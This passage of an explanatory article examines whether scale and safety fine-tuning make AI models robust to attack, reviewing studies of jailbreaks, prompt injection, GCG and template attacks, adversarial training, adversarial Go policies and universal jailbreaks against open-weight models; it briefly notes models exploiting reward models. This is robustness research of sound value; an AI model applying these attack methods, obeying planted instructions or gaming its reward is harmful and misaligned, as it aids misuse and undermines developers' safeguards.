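# Whether pretraining followed by safety fine-tuning can make general-purpose AI systems robust to adversarial inputs

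## The release pipeline and what robustness means

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving as intended on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, failure usually means giving help that the developer has forbidden, such as help with a cyberattack, or obeying instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or email.

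Most of these models go through the same release pipeline. A developer trains a very large neural network on text, trains it further to act as a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests, tests it, and releases it. Successive generations have used more data and computing power and have become correspondingly more capable. If resistance to attack also grows with data and computing power, developers can expect to get much of it from ordinary progress. Otherwise, they will have to get it some other way or limit what they release.

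### From raw text to a released model

The first stage is pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Predicting the next line of a computer program or a chemistry textbook takes some grasp of programming or chemistry, so pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and skill. It provides no rules for using them, so a model that has only been pretrained responds to a request for a dangerous recipe by continuing the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may mean giving the recipe.

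Next the developer trains the model on example conversations with good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then starts to answer questions instead of just continuing them. Good examples are expensive to write, and judging an answer is easier than writing one, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A separate network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons, usually based on written principles.

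This step already contains a small adversarial problem. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, pointed out in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) that a model in training tends to exploit the reward model, earning high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. If the reward model fails under this pressure, the assistant learns the wrong behavior.

Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods to train the model on demonstrations of refusal, comparisons that favour harmless answers, and rewards for following the developer's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI believes this reasoning helps the model apply specific safety policies and resist attempts to get around them.

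Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the whole sequence for one current product. Anthropic pretrained the model on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, after removing duplicates and filtering the data. It then fine-tuned the model toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Paid workers chose between answers, rated safety and attacked the model. Anthropic also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model could help an attacker do if every refusal failed.

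Red teams, which are people or programs that play the attacker, test a model before release. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests; another, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI similarly reruns the attacks that worked in earlier testing periods to make sure the fixes still hold, then tests the model with its newest automated attackers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a period of closely monitored internal use between research and public release.

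Developers can release a model in several ways. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone with additional safeguards and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users with looser ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model without surrounding safeguards.

### Average scores and worst cases

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no added instructions from a product, the model avoided helping in 94.67% of cases. In Anthropic's consumer app, whose standing instructions include safety guidance, the figure was 99.53%. These average-case scores measure how often the model behaves well on a fixed set of requests, which nobody rewrote in response to its refusals.

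An attacker does rewrite them. Let f(x) equal 1 if the system fails on request x and 0 if it behaves, and let A(x) be the set of inputs the attacker may substitute for x in pursuit of the same end, x itself included. Then

average-case failure = E[f(x)]

adversarial failure = E[max f(x′) over all x′ in A(x)]

where E is the average over requests. Adversarial failure can never be lower than average-case failure, and it can be enormously higher. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful requests as first worded still has an adversarial failure rate of 100% if each of them has a single rewording that works.

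No one can search every wording, so no one can calculate that maximum. Testers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs, or of attempts, on which the system fails against one attacker with a given budget. A high rate shows that the system is weak, but a low rate may reflect either a strong defence or a poor attacker.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, count only the examples that a model handled correctly before the attack, so that errors the model would make anyway aren't counted as vulnerability to attack. A model that refused every request would score perfectly against jailbreaks, so developers also publish over-refusal rates. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless but sensitive requests when it had no product instructions, and 0.34% in the consumer app.

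### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. It may be a single message or a long conversation that approaches the forbidden subject gradually. Some cases don't clearly fit this definition. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, and in 10 of them the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that were each defensive or educational, without revealing the overall goal. Four of those 10 sessions ended in a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), each time with a second, weaker model supplying critical steps. Anthropic notes that its policy permits the separate requests. Fable 5.1 therefore handled each message as its developer intended, although the attacker still benefited from the answers.

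A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Anthropic uses this breadth as one of four measures of a jailbreak's severity, along with how much ability the attacker gains, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Without a universal jailbreak, an attacker may have to find a new trick for each question, but once someone discovers one, others can use it without repeating that work.

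In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read while working for someone else, so the user is the victim. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. When an employee asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent sends the messages out if the attack works. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. OpenAI also uses the term for users' attempts to override a developer's instructions, which it calls direct prompt injection, as opposed to the indirect, planted kind.

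Attacks also differ in how closely they are tailored to their target. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they overstate the robustness of new models. OpenAI built its static jailbreak test from prompts that attacker models had produced against past GPT models, and it says lower scores for those older models were expected. To check that GPT-6 Astra could resist more than the attackers used to generate its training data, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not been used for that purpose. It also ran adaptive attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns in response to the model's replies.

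Finally, attackers differ in their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output and so help guide the search for a failure. Howe and colleagues used both kinds of attack. Normally only the developer has white-box access to a closed commercial model, but everyone has it to an open-weight model, and an attacker can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Closed models are still at some risk from white-box methods, because an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another.

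### What a budget buys

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, a hundred tries give the attacker about a 63% chance.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
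| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt is ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts. To limit an attacker with 10,000 attempts to a 1% chance of success, a defender needs a failure rate of about one in a million per attempt. Ordinary safety tests, with hundreds or thousands of prompts, are far too small to confirm a rate that low.

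Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can predict too many successes or too few. Gray Swan, a company that sells automated red-teaming, gave an attacking program 200 tries at planting instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports that 0.3% of the attempts worked against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched on. At that rate, the formula predicts a success in about 45% of the scenarios, or 18 of them, but the program succeeded in 7. Its successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. Whenever the odds vary between targets, using the average p in the formula overstates how many targets will be compromised.

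Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. Anthropic's own automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model, is told when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, so its hundredth attempt should be better than its first. Anthropic fairly points out that outsiders usually know less about their target than its test attackers do, and that repeated failures raise the risk of detection. Neither consideration protects an open-weight model, which attackers can probe in private for as long as they like.

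One of OpenAI's scores gives the attacker a budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A budget can also be measured in computing power or expert hours, and an attack success rate means very little unless the budget is stated.

### The hope, and three versions of it

FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* tests the hope that "scaling up model pretraining, followed by some safety fine-tuning before release" would make models substantially more robust. It then asks the harder question of whether scale and simple defences are sufficient. A model can become much harder to break and still be too easy to break for its intended use. How much robustness is enough depends on the potential harm. A failure rate that would be tolerable for crude jokes would be alarming for help with a pathogen.

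The hope comes in three versions, which differ in how much the developer does beyond making the model larger.

1. Scale alone suffices. A big enough model with enough pretraining resists attack without any training aimed at safety.
2. Scale plus ordinary safety fine-tuning suffices. The developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and a capable model extends the lesson to disguised ones.
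3. Scale plus heavy adversarial training suffices. The developer attacks the model, trains it to behave correctly on the attacks that worked, and repeats the cycle many times.

Someone who accepts the claim about scale alone should accept the other two, provided the extra training does no damage. Evidence against scale alone doesn't refute the other two claims, but a model that still fails after heavy adversarial training is evidence against all three. OpenAI put Astra through extensive adversarial training, using an automated attacker it calls GPT-Red. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals.

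In addition to those refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers around the model to check for misuse, and it looks for abuse after the fact. Other developers use similar outer filters. The claim that a trained model plus outer filters suffices is therefore about a larger system, and it could be true even if all three versions of the hope were false. It does not apply to models released with open weights, since users can run them without the filters.

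Confusing the model with the system can badly distort a result. In the Gray Swan coding test, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% against Sonnet 5. But Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had redirected 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks worked. The 9.26% rate therefore describes the product a customer would use, but it is nearly worthless as a measurement of Fable 5.1.

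### Grounds for hope and for doubt

One reason for optimism is that larger language models follow instructions more reliably and are better at working out what a person wants. Many jailbreaks disguise the purpose of a request, and a model that recognises that purpose can refuse. A capable model reading email should likewise be able to tell a stranger's command from its employer's. There was also some support from computer vision, where Howe and colleagues recount that more pretraining data and larger networks had both improved robustness.

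Recognising a request and declining it are separate abilities, however, and greater skill can give attackers new routes. A model that can learn from examples in a long prompt can learn bad behaviour from them. Howe and colleagues cite work by Anil and others (2024) in which such attacks were often more successful against larger models. Larger versions of some earlier language models also gave more wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple attacks could beat even game-playing systems stronger than any human.

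The strongest reason for doubt was the record of image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture. Other researchers soon found such adversarial examples in speech recognition, image captioning and systems trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers proposed defences, but most were later broken. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied largely on hiding useful gradients from the attacker. They broke six of those completely and one in part. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen more, including defences whose inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

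Adversarial training held up better than most other defences. It generally reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and it protected mainly against the kinds and sizes of change used in training. Later studies measured how robustness in vision grows with computing power and concluded that scale alone would not make vision models fully robust. Howe and colleagues say that more than a decade of research has produced no reliable defence.

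Text differs from images in ways that make it unclear whether the analogy holds. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to a sentence, and searching for a failure is harder. But vision researchers usually limited the attacker to tiny changes in pixel values, while someone writing to a chatbot can say anything. There was little direct evidence on language models. Ganguli and colleagues had found in 2022 that larger models were somewhat harder to red-team, but the correlation was weak and they had compared only three sizes.

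## Does scale help? The FAR.AI study of classifiers and chat models

Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Howe and colleagues wanted many sizes that differed in little else, so they used Pythia, a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten have much the same design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text. Because Pythia is weak by modern standards, the study also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a less clean test of the effect of size because its range is narrower and its training data is unpublished, but it is closer to the models people use.

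### Why classifiers

Most of the experiments used classifiers, which choose between two labels, instead of chatbots. The researchers replaced each model's final layer, which normally scores possible next tokens, with a small layer that picks a label. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples. Replacing the layer removes some parameters, so the smallest Pythia classifier has 7.6 million parameters and the largest has 11.6 billion.

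The study used six classification tasks. Two are standard: in Spam, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless, it compares two conversations and picks the one in which the assistant behaved better, which is the kind of judgement a reward model makes. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether two strings are identical, and in WordLength, which of two words is longer.

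Attacks on classifiers are easier to score than attacks on chatbots, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Ten stray tokens at the end of a spam email don't make it legitimate, so if the model changes its answer, the attack has worked. Deciding whether a chatbot has given harmful help takes judgement, usually by another model. Very small models can also do most of the classification tasks, which lets the researchers compare models across three orders of magnitude in size. The smallest Pythia classifier got 98% of emails and 86% of film reviews right before any attack. Small models find refusal harder. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model refused only 55.6% of harmful requests when nobody was attacking it, and only the versions with 3 billion parameters or more passed 90%. Classifiers also matter in their own right, since developers use them as outer filters.

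The study used three attacks, each of which adds a short run of tokens to the input without changing the rest. RandomToken, the crudest, tries random tokens until the model errs or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to improve its tokens step by step. BEAST is a black-box search that chooses its tokens one at a time. A real spammer could also reword the email.

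### Size without safety training

On film reviews, ten iterations of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, the same attack succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 123.7 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and Harmless but not on spam, and there was no obvious trend on Helpful.

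Chance accounts for much of this. In early experiments reported in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI researchers retrained classifiers from different random starting points and from different snapshots taken late in pretraining. These arbitrary choices could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. FAR.AI's explanation is that training can arrive at any of many solutions that are about equally accurate on ordinary text. Some of these solutions also resist attack, but a model's size has little effect on whether it ends up with one of them.

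*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar element of luck in jailbreaks, with identically trained models breaking on different ones. Average vulnerability fell with size, from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.491 at 1 billion, where 1 would mean that every sampled attempt worked, but jailbreaks still worked on the larger models about half the time.

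Reward models show the same irregularity at larger sizes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three strong reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none known to have had adversarial training. Attacks that inserted whole sentences worked more often as the models grew, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool.

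Extra computing power helped attackers much more dependably than extra parameters helped defenders. Let ρ be the share of attacks that succeed and κ the compute the attacker spends. Howe and colleagues found that their results lay roughly along a line:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model, task and attack. When success is rare, the formula reduces to about ρ = 10ᵇκᵃ. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who used four times as much compute would succeed twice as often. Larger models often had a smaller a, so additional compute helped the attacker less, but it always helped. The rate of under 20% on film reviews is for ten iterations of the attack, and an attacker can run more.

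These results are strong evidence against the idea that scale alone is enough. A developer could have believed it after testing only film reviews, but would have concluded nearly the opposite after testing only spam.

### Chat models that have had safety training

The study's one refusal test gave a much clearer result. The researchers ran GCG against the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply answered the question. The larger the model, the less often the attack worked. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. In their view, size does little by itself but lets a model learn more from each safety example.

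The experiment doesn't prove this, because the chat models also faced a different task from the classifiers. But older evidence supports it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that in the red-teaming study by Ganguli and others, larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with human feedback, while size made little difference for the other models.

Later studies of chat models find that larger models are often more robust, but they differ on how consistent the effect is. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families. Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral broke the pattern, so the study calls parameter count an unreliable proxy for safety. Putting a request inside a public jailbreak template multiplied every model's odds of failure by about 5 to 18 (an increase of 1.7 to 2.9 in log-odds).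 A model that failed on 2% of plain requests would fail on roughly 10% to 27% of the same requests inside a template.

*JailBound* (2026) found that mid-sized models in three families were easier to break than both the smaller and the larger ones tested. These models had 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. The same 14-billion Qwen2.5 model had been the most robust of its family in the FAR.AI refusal test, so different attacks can evidently rank the same models differently.

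In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) show how large that difference can be. They attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured the compute an attacker needed for a 50% success rate, in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs). They compared GCG with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and with a low-compute attack that tries ready-made templates.

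| Attack | Compute for 50% success, 0.5B | Compute for 50% success, 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | Success within ten steps, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Attacking the larger model with GCG takes twenty times as much compute. Part of that increase comes from running a bigger model, which the attack has to query at every step, but the fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is a real gain. With templates, the compute needed rose only 2.8 times and the attack still nearly always worked. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so the twentyfold figure is a poor measure of how safe the 7-billion-parameter model is.

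Attacks written in readable text may even work better on more capable models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between the size of small language models and average attack success. But for two attacks written in meaningful text, the correlations were positive, at 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to fail more. The study explains this by suggesting that a larger model understands a disguised request better and is therefore more able to act on it. This explanation does not apply to gibberish suffixes. The comparisons mix models from different developers, so differences in safety training could be hiding or exaggerating the effect of size.

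### Training against the attacks

Howe and colleagues next gave their classifiers adversarial training, using the following procedure:

1. Start with a classifier that already does its task and an empty pool of attacked examples.
2. Attack 200 randomly chosen training examples, aiming at the model as it now stands, and add the results to the pool with their correct labels.
3. Put together 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and for those the model handles worst.
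4. Train the model on these examples and save a copy.
5. Go back to step 2 with a slightly stronger attack.

The attack has to get stronger during training because a hardened model soon stops failing against an attack of fixed strength. With GCG, the budget rose from 8 to 64 iterations over the run. The researchers then tested saved copies of the model on new examples, using up to 128 iterations.

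On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, the 2024 paper by Howe, Zajac and colleagues on the early experiments, reports that a small classifier with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

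Larger models did need fewer rounds of training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute in total because each round used more. Needing fewer examples could be very valuable if people have to write the attacks by hand. If a program can generate them with little compute, a smaller model may be the better choice. In the 2024 experiments, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better protection than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less compute.

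In the 2025 paper, large models that began with an advantage kept it, but all sizes improved at about the same rate as training went on. This corrected an early impression that larger models pull further ahead during training.

Canale reanalysed the published data to measure how much compute each Pythia spam classifier needed to bring attack success down to 10%. He fixed his method before looking at the outcomes. The compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. Doubling a model's size therefore raises the compute needed to defend it by about half. Pretraining compute doubles, so defence takes a smaller share of it as models grow, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest model in his sample to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

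This is the most encouraging number in this line of research, but it may be too low. To keep compute comparable, the original experiment gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest only 5, and the attack strengthened at a different pace in each. That probably inflated the compute figures for the small models and flattened the trend. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the data on them are too sparse to show whether the number is too low.

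### Attacks the model has not seen

Developers rarely know which attack a model will face. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against GCG and tested them with BEAST, the protection carried over at every model size. However, BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG and, like GCG, adds its text to the end of the input.

Changing the attack's position was a harder test. The researchers first tested the GCG-trained classifiers with the attack tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the researchers moved the attack to the front, no model of any size reliably withstood it. They ran this last test only once per model because it was expensive, but chance is unlikely to explain a failure at every size.

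The classifiers seem to have learned a rule closer to "ignore anything odd near the end" than to "ignore anything odd in the text", which would cover all three positions. Larger models could apply the rule a little farther from the end, which is a real benefit of scale, but it eventually failed for them too.

The 2024 and 2025 papers disagree about which models benefit more from training on a weak attack. In 2024, Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against RandomToken and tested them with ten iterations of GCG. Attack success fell below 25% after four rounds of training for models with over 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for smaller ones. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* suggests that the larger models had learned an abstract notion of defence, such as ignoring the last ten tokens when they look suspicious. The 2025 paper reports that small models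 gained more, with attack success against them falling from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models benefited little.

The later test was much harsher, with 128 iterations of GCG, and the training schedule had changed. The 2025 paper also emphasises how much each model improved, whereas the 2024 paper emphasises its final robustness. A simple rule about suspicious endings might stop a short search and protect a small model that would otherwise fail nearly every time, but do little for a large model facing a long search. That would reconcile the two findings, but it is only a guess.

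For a developer, the final attack success rate matters more than the size of the improvement. Canale found that after training on RandomToken, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% for every checkpoint at every model size. The best results were between 15% and 35%.

### Offence against defence

If attackers and defenders both keep spending more, who gains? Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needed to break a single input with 2% probability. Both axes were logarithmic. On such a plot a straight line of slope s means

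A = c · Dˢ

where D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's, and c depends on the model. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence doubles the price of an attack. Take an illustrative slope of 0.8 instead. Doubling the defence then multiplies the price of an attack by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the attacker also doubles their spending, they have about 15% more than they need to stay at 2%, so their success rate goes up. Over a longer race the gap widens: a thousandfold increase in defence raises the attacker's price only 251 times.

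The measured slope was below 1 for every model size, and it was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. In these experiments, the advantage shifts toward the attacker when both sides use more compute on a given model.

The slope doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute at the start. A defender trains the model once to protect every input, while the attacker's figure covers only one attempt on one input. An attacker with a thousand emails to get through needs a thousand times that compute, unless the same text works on all of them.

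The paper's more hopeful claim is that c grows with model size. Larger models sat higher on the plot, so the same relative effort in defence forced attackers to use more compute. If that continued, attacking a model would eventually take more compute than defending it, even with a slope below 1. Nobody has observed this crossover, which is extrapolated from classifiers of at most about 12 billion parameters, mostly under one kind of attack. Canale's reanalysis gives a weak reason to doubt that the trend will continue, because his cost curve seemed to steepen for the largest models, though the evidence fell just short of statistical significance.

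The extrapolation also assumes that attackers must use as much compute as the plot shows, but often they can use less. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared GCG suffixes on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The suffixes worked 15% of the time. That rate is modest, and it levelled off even with longer searches, but the attacker only had to run the search on the small model.

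Attackers also improve with scale. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from 22 open models and used them to try to jailbreak 29 targets, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across over 600 pairings, an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were harder to break. The capability gap between attacker and target mattered most. Attacks did well when the attacker was at least as capable as its target, and success fell rapidly once the target was more capable.

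This makes scale a good defence against an attacker whose own capability doesn't improve. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become steadily less effective as models improve. Their results also imply that each new open-weight model endangers older systems still in use. However, the comparison between targets cannot isolate the effect of capability, because more capable models may also have had more safety work. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability scores predicted, an advantage that later Llama releases didn't keep. Panfilov and colleagues take the early models as evidence that heavy safety tuning can keep a model secure for longer.

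Defenders also have room to improve, because GCG is a slow way to generate training examples. Howe and colleagues point out that perturbing a model's internal activity takes less compute and might change the slope. Experiments on classifiers can't show whether similar training protects chat models against people who adapt to it.

### A test case: superhuman Go programs

If enough capability eventually gave defenders an advantage over attackers, we would probably see it in the board game Go. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, their opponents can only place a stone or pass, and they learn by playing against an adversary from the start.

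In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new version exploited a deeper flaw, in which KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to respond when its opponent is about to capture it.

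This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned to carry out the attack unaided.

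In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from hand-made positions featuring the cyclic trap. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, each of which involved training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the updated KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches.

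Each of the two trained defences largely stopped the attacks it had seen. The researchers then trained new attackers against all three defended programs:

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
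| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move, so none of its losses came from generally weak play. The gift attack took only 6% as much compute as its target, and the fresh attacker in the fifth row took less than 5%.

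The defences had some effect. That fresh attacker won only 4% of games when its target searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's own account of the work, reports that the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 program dropped from 65% to 27% when the program's search grew to 65,536 positions. Extra search, roughly the Go equivalent of letting a language model reason for longer, made attacks harder but did not reliably stop them.

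Training against any one known attack also took fairly little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks used 18 times as much compute as training against them. Finding attacks faster might therefore let a defender train against many more of them, and Tseng and colleagues recommend working on faster methods.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer stressed in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the new attacker and the one that beat the vision transformer both still used cyclic groups. This suggests a single stubborn flaw rather than an endless supply, but the flaw persisted despite a published description and thousands of training examples. A person can explain it to a novice in a few minutes. The programs learned to recognise particular rings, much as the classifiers learned to treat particular positions in the text as suspect, but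 neither kind of training produced the general idea.

KataGo, however, was never pretrained on human writing or fine-tuned to refuse anything. It learned by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is the cause of its weakness, because a program that only plays itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. The vision transformer was also beaten, so the convolutional network cannot be the only cause. But the vision transformer learned by self-play too, so the experiments cannot show whether the problem comes from self-play or from deep learning in general. If it comes from self-play, the Go results are a poor guide to language models, which learn from far more varied material. If it comes from how neural networks generalise from examples, greater capability is unlikely to remove it from language models either.

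## Refusal training on its own: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Language models are trained on the varied material that KataGo lacked. When an open-weight model is run without external filters, any refusal has to come from the model itself. Open-weight releases are therefore the most direct test of whether scale and ordinary safety fine-tuning are enough to make a model robust to adversarial inputs.

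It is also a hard test, because people who run a model on their own machines can edit its parameters or write the first words of its reply. If someone finds a weakness later, the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

In 2026 FAR.AI published tests of two of the most capable open-weight models, both from Chinese companies.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks, none of which required expertise in machine learning.

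| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for an earlier model | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | The user's message and the standing instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Supplied opening to the reply | Both of these and the start of the reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

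The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the help it gave was competent.

The success of the first attack is the most damaging result. Someone had posted the attack on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. The same text worked for every request, so it is a universal jailbreak that a person with no skill can copy.

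The testers used DeepSeek's own paid API and did not download the weights, so they tested V4-Pro together with any filters DeepSeek runs around it. This makes the attack results more worrying, because the attacks got past any such filters, and a person with the weights wouldn't face them at all. The perfect score on direct requests is less informative, since a filter could have blocked some of them.

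FAR.AI's write-up doesn't give the number of requests or include a reply from DeepSeek. It also can't show how well refusal training works at its best, because DeepSeek either didn't train V4-Pro against a widely shared jailbreak or did so without success, and training against one such jailbreak is about the easiest adversarial training a developer can do. Still, V4-Pro's size and capability and its learned refusal of direct requests gave it almost no protection against a person with 15 minutes to spend.

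### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest Pythia model in FAR.AI's classifier experiments.

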